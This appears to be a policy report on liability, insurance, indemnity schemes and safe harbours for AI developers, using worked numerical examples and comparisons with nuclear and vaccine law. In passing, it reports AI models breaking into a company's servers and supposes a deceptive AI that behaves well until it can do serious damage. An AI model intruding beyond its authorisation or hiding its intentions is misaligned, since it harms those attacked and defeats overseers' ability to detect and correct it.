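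The scheme has never had to cover a catastrophe like the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Victims would depend on Congress to compensate them for almost half of their losses.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because without it operators would have to insure against larger accidents or risk bankruptcy. An article published by the libertarian Cato Institute also describes the act as an implicit subsidy. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* put the subsidy's value at about $600,000 per reactor a year, well under 1% of the cost of new nuclear power. Grist, an environmental magazine, cites an Energy Information Administration estimate of about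 $30 million per reactor a year in 1991 dollars.

Any such estimate depends on how often extremely rare accidents happen, which nobody has enough experience to know. The budget office's figures also seem inconsistent. It described an accident that would cost $500 billion and happen three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year rather than $600,000. Either figure would make the subsidy small, but neither deserves much confidence. A cap on AI liability would be even harder to value, since engineers have detailed models of how reactors fail but nothing comparable for AI.

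### Insurers' retreat from AI

AI developers face a shortage of insurance much like the one that led to the nuclear act. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims.

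Businesses that use AI may soon lose insurance cover too. In 2026, more than 60 American insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover because of an accusation alone. Insurers don't have to use every exclusion they file, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

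Many existing policies still cover AI without mentioning it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that insurers have not priced this risk and may have taken on far more of it than they realise. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because few burn down on the same day. But three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models that other products build on, so a flaw in one supplier's model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

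Trout and colleagues nevertheless think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they shared data and tested the systems they insure. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, and so has a reason to be optimistic. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance-law scholars whom CSIS cites, also think the fears are exaggerated, partly because insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

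### Compulsory insurance for developers

In 2024 Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, published two proposals based partly on the nuclear scheme. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes rules for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable whether or not it had been careless, and victims could not sue anyone else, such as the company that deployed the model. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance.

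A company can never pay more than it has, so a cap on liability need not encourage carelessness. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $150 billion in harm. Victims could recover at most $50 billion under ordinary liability, but $100 billion under a cap of that amount backed by compulsory insurance. Trout expects that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less AI work without making them more careful.

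Compulsory insurance would also correct for overconfidence. The developers that most underestimate the dangers may be the most successful, since they spend less time and money on precautions. A premium would turn a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly bill. The insurers would have a lot to lose, so Trout expects them to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done.

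Insurers have not always acted this way. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS discusses, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. Trout replies that catastrophic risks are too large for insurers to cover separately, so they would have to form a pool, and a developer could not leave it for a more lenient insurer. That is a good reply if the pool forms, but $300 million of cover for OpenAI is only 0.15% of a $200 billion cap.

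Making only the developer liable also has a drawback. If a power company connected a model to its control systems against the developer's advice and caused a long blackout, the developer would pay and the power company would not. Trout argues that deployers have less influence over safety as models become more autonomous. That may be true on average, but developer-only liability would still give this power company no reason to be careful.

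### A government indemnity with a risk-based fee

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) deals with losses too large for any private insurer. Under its proposal, developers of models above a compute threshold would have to join a government indemnity scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The threshold would account for improvements in algorithms, so it would become outdated more slowly than a fixed number of operations.

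The fee would rise with the estimated risk. Nuclear operators' indemnity fees depended on a plant's maximum power, so the fees gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. Under Trout's scheme, a government agency would put a dollar value on each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely it was. Suppose the experts thought a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss, and so the fee, would be $50 million. If the developer's safety work persuaded the experts to halve their estimate, the developer would save $25 million.

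The survey would include developers, because they know the most about their own models, but they would also want low fees. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

For example, suppose the experts predict that 15% of the group will call a model dangerous, and 30% do. Experts who answered "dangerous" earn a reward because that answer was twice as common as predicted, while those who answered "safe" receive a penalty because only 70% chose it, not the predicted 85%. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so an expert who privately considers the model dangerous will usually expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, and can expect to do best by giving it.

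The method works only if most respondents are honest. Trout would recruit mainly independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and possibly ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If all the experts overlook the same danger, they will honestly report too low a probability, and the fee will be too low.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a formula that favours projects with several backers. The government would add up the square roots of the contributions and square the total to get the project's budget. If four developers gave $1 million each, the budget would be $16 million and the government would provide the other $12 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. Trout accepts that the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

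No scheme could compensate anyone for human extinction, because there would be nobody left to pay or be paid. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a developer either, and Trout notes that even governments could not pay a judgment for such a loss. A fee charged in advance could still discourage dangerous training, but its size would depend on how the government valued the loss.

The Congressional Budget Office used a figure of $5 million per death for nuclear accidents. At that rate, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $40 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that would justify a fee of $40 billion for one training run. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $1.4 billion on the earlier assumptions, so the fee would effectively ban the run.

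### Public money for the largest losses

Taxpayers may already be indemnifying AI developers for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether the industry is too big to fail, meaning so important to the economy or national security that the government would have to rescue it after a disaster. Developers who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. A formal scheme could reduce this moral hazard by charging them in advance, but a fee set too low would give them a cheap official guarantee.

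In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Henson (2025) also proposes government-backed insurance modelled on the nuclear act. Henson's examples include self-driving cars and risk-management tools in health care. The case for public money seems weaker for car crashes than for catastrophes, because crashes usually happen separately and insurers can learn to price them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, Henson (2026) calls for specialised insurance against claims that algorithms have injured people.

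CSIS would reserve public money for the very largest losses. It would have Congress prepare the scheme but wait for better data before setting the terms. CSIS draws on an outline by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the federal government would pay only for losses above that. Developers and insurers would therefore still have a lot to lose.

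An AI failure may be much harder to define than a nuclear accident, which happens at a known place, under one regulator, and usually at one plant. If the same flaw made software at 5,000 companies delete customer records over six months, lawyers could argue that this was one accident or 5,000. The answer might decide whether the losses were large enough to qualify for public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". CSIS recommends settling the definition in advance and cites the drug company Merck, which had about $1.4 billion at stake when it fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack.

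### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also take on some of the risk. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose a version of the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. The money would remain available even if the developer went bankrupt.

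The yearly cost would be high. Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14% because the risk is uncertain. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

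Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so that careful developers paid less. The index would have to be reliable, or developers could save money by improving their scores without making their models safer. The bond's terms would also have to define what counts as a disaster. A court judgment would be an accurate but slow trigger for payment. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would release the money faster but might be a poor sign of actual harm.

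An AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so many investors would lose on both the bonds and their shares. Some could protect themselves by betting against those shares when they buy the bonds. Reti and Weil add that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed. Investors might also simply not have understood the product.

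### A $20 billion loss

In a hypothetical scheme combining these arrangements, ten developers each have $500 million of insurance and a $500 million catastrophe bond, and each promises to pay up to $1 billion towards any member's accident. The government adds up to $5 billion, and the law caps total liability at $16 billion. One member's model then disrupts payment systems across the country and causes $20 billion in losses.

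| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's insurance | Insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | $0.5 billion |
| Shared industry payments | Ten developers, $1 billion each | $10 billion |
| Federal indemnity | Taxpayers | $5 billion |
| Loss above the cap | Victims, unless Congress helps them | $4 billion |

Apart from premiums and bond payments, the developer responsible for the loss pays $1 billion, or 5% of it. Each of its nine rivals pays the same amount, however careful it has been. The scheme could let the rivals recover their money from a reckless member, or charge riskier members more. Otherwise, the threat of having to pay gives each developer only a modest reason to prevent its own accidents.

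It does give developers a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. According to Trout, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's senior executives. AI developers might find this harder because they compete directly and would not want rivals examining their unreleased models.

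Whether the scheme helps victims depends on how much the developer could pay without it. If the developer had only $3 billion and no insurance, an ordinary lawsuit would leave victims with $17 billion in unpaid losses, $13 billion more than under the scheme. If the developer had $100 billion and victims could prove their case, an ordinary lawsuit would pay them in full, while the scheme's cap would leave them $4 billion short.

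### What suppliers already promise their customers

Some AI suppliers already indemnify business customers, but mainly against intellectual property claims. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all do this, according to CSIS. If a publisher sues a company because a chatbot's answer copied a book, the supplier will defend the company and pay the damages, provided the company has kept to the terms.

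Indemnity terms can require customers to keep safety features switched on. In September 2023, Microsoft announced its Customer Copyright Commitment, which promised to protect customers who had used the guardrails and content filters built into its products. OpenAI announced a similar promise, Copyright Shield, two months later, and its service terms excluded customers who had disabled or ignored its filtering or safety features. A customer that turns off a filter to get fewer refusals may therefore have to pay for a copyright case itself. This gives customers a reason to leave filters on, although a filter that stops copying does little to prevent a cyberattack.

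For most other harms, suppliers limit what they owe. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other large suppliers offer comparable terms. Suppose a recruitment firm pays $200,000 a year for a model that discriminates against older applicants, and a court orders the firm to pay those applicants $5 million. The firm could recover at most $200,000 from its supplier.

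These contracts neither bind nor help outsiders, who can still sue the developer in tort. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its servers in July 2026. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of compute for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

Cautious businesses could choose closed models because self-hosted open-weight ones come without such promises, but there is little evidence that many have. Cooley wrote in August 2026 that businesses were adopting more open-weight models, but gave no figures. The growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that price mattered more to its customers than an indemnity did, though a bank's lawyers may well care more about the indemnity.

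A better test would compare hosting companies that sell the same open-weight model on different terms. Any extra that customers paid for a version with an indemnity would show how much they valued the promise, apart from the quality of the model. Cooley notes that some hosts may offer contractual protection. A business could then use a model whose developer promises nothing and still have a company to hold to account. Such an offer could persuade businesses to use hosts that a regulator can reach instead of running open-weight models privately, though it might not draw them away from open-weight models altogether.

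## When would legal protection change what developers do?

Legal protection changes a developer's behaviour only if it is worth more to the developer than the safety work it requires. The effect of a ban depends on a similar calculation, so one simple model can cover both.

### When compliance pays

A developer that cares only about money will meet a safety standard if

*L* + *pF* + *M* > *C*.

*L* is the expected liability for damages that a developer avoids by complying. *F* is the penalty for breaking the rule and *p* is the chance of getting caught, so *pF* is the expected penalty. *M* is the profit from markets that admit only compliant models. *C* is the cost of complying, including any delay. A safe harbour affects *L*, and a ban affects *pF* and *M*.

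Someone who publishes a model anonymously and owns nothing has no liability to remove, no money for a fine and no customers to lose, so legal protection gives them nothing and a ban achieves little. Protection and bans therefore influence largely the same organisations. An exception is a foreign laboratory with American customers but no American assets. It would lose sales if a ban closed the market, but it has little use for immunity because American courts would struggle to collect damages from it.

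### Four companies and one standard

In this invented example, an AI accident would cost $3 billion. If a developer spends nothing on care, the chance of an accident is 2%. Spending $10 million lowers it to 1%, and spending $18 million lowers it to 0.5%. Courts make the developer pay for any accident it causes, even if it was careful, until its money runs out. Nobody has insurance, and each developer chooses the cheapest option.

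Each figure in the table is the cost of care plus the damages the company should expect to pay, in millions of dollars. For example, a company with $600 million that spends nothing on care has a 2% chance of losing $600 million, which is $12 million on average.

| Company's assets | Spends nothing | Spends $10 million | Spends $18 million | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 0 + 60 = 60 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 18 + 15 = 33 | $18 million |
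| $1.5 billion | 0 + 30 = 30 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 18 + 7.5 = 25.5 | $10 million |
| $600 million | 0 + 12 = 12 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 18 + 3 = 21 | Nothing |
| $200 million | 0 + 4 = 4 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 18 + 1 = 19 | Nothing |

The government now offers full immunity to any developer that spends $10 million on care. The company with $3 billion accepts, because $10 million is much less than $33 million, and it cuts its spending on care from $18 million. The company with $1.5 billion spends $10 million either way but no longer risks paying damages. The company with $600 million starts taking care, because immunity costs $10 million and doing nothing costs $12 million. The company with $200 million expects to lose only $4 million, so it ignores the offer.

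The next table shows the average loss that victims have to bear themselves.

| Company's assets | Chance of an accident | Victims' average loss without immunity | Victims' average loss with immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Rises from 0.5% to 1% | $0 | $30 million |
| $1.5 billion | Stays at 1% | $15 million | $30 million |
| $600 million | Falls from 2% to 1% | $48 million | $30 million |
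| $200 million | Stays at 2% | $56 million | $56 million |

People at risk from the $600 million company are better off on average, even though they can no longer sue, because accidents happen half as often. If an accident does happen, they get nothing instead of sharing $600 million. People at risk from the largest company fare worst, because they lose full compensation and an accident becomes twice as likely.

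In this example, immunity makes a company safer only if the company has between $500 million and $1 billion. Poorer companies refuse the offer, companies with $1 billion to $1.6 billion behave as before, and richer ones take less care. The effect depends on a company's wealth relative to the harm it could cause. If the harm from the accident and the costs of care were 100 times as large, immunity would make companies with $50 billion to $100 billion safer.

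A weaker shield can still reduce safety. Suppose a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, one option in Ball's framework, halves a compliant developer's chance of having to pay. Complying would then cost the company with $600 million a total of $13 million, so it would continue to do nothing. The largest company would still cut its spending on care to $10 million, though this would save it only a little. The shield would therefore make one company more dangerous without making any company safer. If the presumption removed only a third of the liability, no company would change its spending on care.

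Testing delays can also cost a developer more than it gains from legal protection. The $600 million company gains only $2 million by accepting full immunity. If an official test delayed its new model by 30 days, at $100,000 in lost profit per day, the company would lose $3 million and so would refuse. A government that wants more developers to volunteer might therefore do as well by speeding up its tests as by offering more protection.

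### Why the court's standard matters

The example assumes strict liability, but most American claims against AI developers would probably allege negligence, under which a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts required $18 million of care, the companies with $3 billion and $1.5 billion would both spend it to escape liability, and a $10 million safe harbour would then make both less careful. If courts instead accepted $10 million as enough, all four companies would behave as they do under the shield, and formal immunity would only give them more certainty.

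A safe harbour works much like a negligence rule whose standard a regulator has set in advance. Courts can demand more care than is customary in an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, although most tugboats had none. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Full immunity would stop a court from finding a compliant AI developer negligent for skipping a cheap precaution that the official standard left out.

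Kierans and colleagues nevertheless argue that a cap on liability could encourage frontier developers to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, as they think the nuclear industry's cap did.

### Companies that cannot pay

The companies with $600 million and $200 million are judgment-proof because neither could pay for a $3 billion accident. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were only $30,000. Such a person may take too little care, and may also take up an activity too dangerous to be worthwhile.

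Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Taking care removes a company's liability under negligence, but only lowers its chance of having to pay under strict liability. Immunity therefore works on the $600 million company when the threat of paying for every accident does not. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability does better when spending on care leaves the company less money to pay damages. That effect is tiny here, because care costs only $10 million of the company's $600 million.

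Judgment-proof companies also have little reason to buy insurance. If the $600 million company bought full cover, four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A law could require it to buy full cover. If the insurer could see how much care the company took and set a fair price, the company's total cost would be lowest when it spent $18 million on care. But if the insurer couldn't see this, the premium would be the same however careless the company was, and in Shavell's model the company would take no care.

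That is moral hazard, and it can arise with or without insurance. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that a judgment-proof company already takes risks at other people's expense. Friedman proposes making rival AI companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot, preferably only after that company has spent all its own money. In the example, the $600 million company would still lose everything, and its rivals would owe the other $2.4 billion. That would give AI companies a reason to watch one another, as in the nuclear industry.

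Regulators could also exclude companies whose assets fall below a set minimum. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep out companies whose work would be worthwhile. A $3 billion minimum would exclude three of the four companies here, even if they were willing to spend $18 million on care and could easily pay the remaining average loss of $15 million.

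The larger the disaster, the more AI developers are judgment-proof. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a judgment of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it, but smaller developers might not. For comparison, Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. No developer could pay for an AI disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

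Some evidence from other industries suggests that companies behave this way. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect. One of them, by the economist Judson Boomhower, found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes in oil and gas drilling.

### Using rules and lawsuits together

Most safety rules do not excuse a company from lawsuits, and for a good economic reason. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that help decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each method costs to run.

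In AI, developers usually know their own models best, which favours liability over regulation. But they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and the victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. Both problems favour regulation.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why it is often best to use both liability and regulation. In this model, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it must set one standard for all. The standard makes companies with few assets take some care, while the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

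In the paper's numerical example, accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best standard without lawsuits requires about $86 of care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the regulator can lower the standard to $70 because most companies will exceed it anyway. If they have only $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, lawsuits provide no added benefit and the best standard remains about $86.

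A regulator can set a fairly low safety standard while victims can still sue, because the threat of lawsuits gives developers a second incentive to take care. Immunity removes that incentive, so the standard has to be higher to achieve the same safety. Some recent safe harbour bills would instead give broad immunity in return for little more than published documents.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, object to such bargains. They argue that immunity in return for light requirements, such as transparency or outside verification, would greatly weaken developers' reasons to do more than the rules require. It would also undermine insurance, because a company that victims cannot sue has little reason to buy it, and the company's premium would no longer reflect the danger it creates.

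The best economic argument for a shield is that fear of lawsuits would otherwise prevent some useful work. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should sometimes block tort claims entirely, when an innovation is worth more to society than to the company that makes it. Suppose the $3 billion company has a project that would give the public $50 million in benefits and earn the company $20 million before the costs of care and damages. The company would abandon the project without immunity, because care and damages would cost it $33 million. With immunity, it would spend $10 million on care and go ahead. Society would gain $70 million in benefits, at a cost of $10 million in care and $30 million in average harm.

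That is a gain, but a subsidy could produce a larger one. If the government paid the company $14 million and left it liable, the company would go ahead and still spend $18 million on care, and society's net gain would be $37 million instead of $30 million. The argument for protection also depends on liability stopping valuable projects. It may well be stopping some medical or open-weight models, but leading developers do not appear to be holding back because of it.

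### When developers are racing

Competition raises the cost of compliance, because a developer that stops to test its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

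When the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), both developers would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to rush. Here *s* is how many times as fast a developer becomes by skipping precautions, so if *s* is 1.5, the range is about 33% to 78%. Developers take precautions without outside pressure when the risk is higher than this, and gain more on average by rushing when it is lower.

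Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to work safely. The agreement holds only if both promise, and a developer that breaks it loses speed as a punishment. A developer that never promised goes unpunished. In the simulations, these agreements usually made developers safer when their interests conflicted. They also avoided the problem with punishing all risk-taking, which slowed developers even when rushing was beneficial in the model.

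The result supports voluntary schemes with real penalties for cheating. When punishing a cheat also hurt the developer imposing the punishment, some participants in the simulations promised to be safe and then broke their word. A safe harbour penalises cheating if a developer that cheats loses its protection, though this would do little to deter a company with too few assets to pay damages.

However, the model counts only the developers' own gains and losses, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable in it. If the disaster also killed bystanders, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower risks, and leaving developers free to refuse would look far less attractive. The successful strategy in the model also requires careful developers to drop their precautions when a rival won't promise. In a real race, one refusal by a Chinese or American laboratory could therefore make everyone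 less safe. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, lists as an open question which rules best align competing companies with public safety.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models more ordinary failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Tsoy considers one developer that sells its model to several competing businesses. Minimum safety rules increase spending on safety, whether they apply to the developer or its customers, but strict rules reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market. This differs from the earlier finding that a weak standard for specialists could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to modelling competition and bargaining between the companies.

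Tsoy also finds that making the developer liable leads to much the same result as leaving its customers to bear the losses, because the two sides negotiate a fee that can reflect the cost. Adjusting the fee probably works well for a paid service. A free model from an unknown developer has no fee to adjust, so the business that uses it bears the whole risk.

### The case for more liability

Some reformers instead want to make developers easier to sue. The draft law in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The draft covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and are powerful enough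 to cause such harm.

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. Its draft would make developers pay for catastrophes even if they had been careful. It would also cancel contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's losses. The draft's thresholds resemble those in Illinois's failed SB 3444, which would have excused developers from liability for catastrophes caused by their carelessness.

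Strict liability would work well against a rich developer, as the first row of the example shows. But it would not solve the problem of companies that cannot pay. The two smallest companies in the example take no care, even though the example already assumes strict liability.

The draft could also shift activity towards foreign open-weight models. A developer that published weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. An American company might decide never to publish weights, while a Chinese laboratory with no American assets could largely ignore the rule. The draft exempts deployers, so an American business would face no new liability for using the Chinese model instead.

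Gabriel Weil, a law professor, also favours strict liability. In an ordinary negligence case over a car crash, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the usual tests, even if those tests are inadequate. Strict liability would make the developer consider whether to release the model at all.

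To deal with disasters too large for anyone to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that a much larger one could easily have happened. If a certain kind of failure causes a $10 trillion catastrophe once for every 1,000 near misses, charging $10 billion for each near miss would make developers pay the full expected cost in advance. If there were only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the charge for each would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay.

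Weil accepts this limit. A deceptive AI system might also behave well until it could do serious damage, leaving no near misses to punish. The law is also a considerable obstacle, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards should be ten or more times the victim's actual loss. A $10 billion penalty for a $10 million accident would be 1,000 times the loss.

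Weil notes that strong liability could also push developers into other countries, and that American victims might then struggle to collect damages. Treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments could help, but they would take years to negotiate and China might not sign them.

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, deals with foreign developers more directly. It would create a federal right to sue over defective AI products. A product that broke a safety rule would be legally defective, but compliance would be only one piece of evidence in the developer's favour. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the victim could sue the deployer instead.

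That last rule could greatly reduce displacement. If the storage company in the vaccine accident had used a free model from an anonymous developer, the hospital could recover its $10 million from that company. The company would then have a strong reason to choose a model whose developer could pay. The bill would also bar foreign developers from deploying their products in the United States until they named an agent there who can receive lawsuits.

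The cost would fall partly on small businesses, which can rarely inspect the models they use. A start-up built on Qwen could become liable for a flaw that only Alibaba could have found. It might pay for an American model instead, or it might have so few assets that the new liability would make little difference. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

### Testing a combined scheme

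A government could combine parts of these ideas by banning only models that fail a safety test, protecting developers whose models pass, and leaving ordinary liability in place for everyone else. It could also require a test before anyone sells or hosts a powerful model in the United States.

| Part of the scheme | Whom it would move | Whom it would mostly leave unmoved |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on models that fail | Large developers, cloud hosts, corporate deployers | People who already have the weights |
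| Protection for models that pass | Developers with assets that no law compels to take the test | Judgment-proof developers, foreign laboratories without American assets |
| Ordinary liability for the rest | Start-ups and deployers with money to lose | Companies that cannot pay, anonymous releasers |
| Market access only after testing | Foreign laboratories with American customers, cloud hosts | Laboratories that earn nothing in the United States |

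Market access would influence the most companies, because it matters even to those that cannot pay damages. In the invented example, the company with $200 million would have to spend $10 million to avoid only $4 million in expected damages. If immunity also came with access to a market worth another $7 million in profit, the company would comply.

Legal protection adds much less once testing is compulsory. The next table compares four schemes for the same four companies. In the two schemes with compulsory testing, the government can make every company spend at least $10 million on care.

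| Scheme | Spending on care, from richest to poorest company | Total average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $18 million, $10 million, $0, $0 | $165 million |
| Voluntary standard with immunity | $10 million, $10 million, $10 million, $0 | $150 million |
| Compulsory standard with immunity | $10 million each | $120 million |
| Compulsory standard, lawsuits still allowed | $18 million, $10 million, $10 million, $10 million | $105 million |

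When every company has to comply anyway, immunity only lets the richest one take less care. Shavell recommends combining a compulsory standard with liability, which also leaves victims some chance of compensation. A different scheme could be better if the cost of testing drove useful companies out of business, or if a legislature would pass a compulsory standard only in return for some legal protection.

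Narrower protection would sacrifice less. Trout finds that market pressure can partly replace liability when accidents hurt a company's own customers, who may leave or negotiate better terms, but bystanders can do neither. A law could therefore limit claims by business customers while letting people such as the hospital's patients sue. It could also withdraw protection from a developer that knew of a flaw the test had missed.

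Cloud hosts might value protection more than foreign developers would, because Amazon has plenty to lose from an American lawsuit and Moonshot has little reason to fear one. If the government tested Kimi K3 and gave hosts some protection once the model passed, businesses could use a tested version on servers that regulators can reach. Moonshot wouldn't have to cooperate, because anyone with enough chips can test a model whose weights are public. Hosts would still need a reason to keep the provider's filters or add their own, so full immunity would be a mistake here too.

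## What have liability shields done in other industries?

American lawmakers and courts have given legal protection to vaccine makers, doctors, medical device manufacturers, businesses that hold personal data and sellers of anti-terrorism equipment. Companies that report their own pollution get smaller fines. These schemes differ widely in what they require of a company and in what remedies they leave for the people it injures.

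### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, American parents began suing over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP), which they blamed for their children's disabilities. Manufacturers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

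Lederle paid much less than it had feared. By the time the compensation scheme was running, the company had spent $48 million on settlements in three years, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. But a company has to plan for the suits it might lose, and Lederle had little to gain from staying in such a small market.

Congress responded in 1986 with a fund for injured people and a shield for manufacturers. Someone who believes a vaccine hurt them files a petition against the government. An official table lists the injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon after a dose they should appear. If the injury matches the table, the government has to pay unless it shows that something else caused the injury. Otherwise, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine was responsible. Claimants never have to prove that the manufacturer made a mistake. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, at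 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, according to the American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*.

A claimant can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but is much less likely to win. The manufacturer owes nothing for side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that this rule bars any claim that a different design would have been safer. Manufacturers can still be liable for a badly made batch, and *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* (Hodge, 2026) calls the idea that they have no liability "more myth than reality".

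The scheme probably helped supply. Lederle and the company that bought it in 1994 kept making the DTP vaccine until 1998, although Pink Sheet reported Lederle's early worry that claimants would leave the scheme and sue. The economist Amy Finkelstein compared diseases affected by three vaccine policies, including the 1986 act, with unaffected diseases. She found that the policies led to about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so the shield can explain only part of the increase in trials. The shield also did not prevent shortages of most routine childhood vaccines in the United States between 2000 and 2002, which resulted partly from manufacturing problems and a company's decision to stop production.

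The shield's effect on vaccine safety is harder to judge, because Congress protected every manufacturer of the listed vaccines at once, leaving no unprotected group for comparison. In her *Bruesewitz* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that nobody would make sure manufacturers kept improving their designs. A DTP vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s. But Japan had introduced such a vaccine in 1981, and American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996, so the change is weak evidence for either side.

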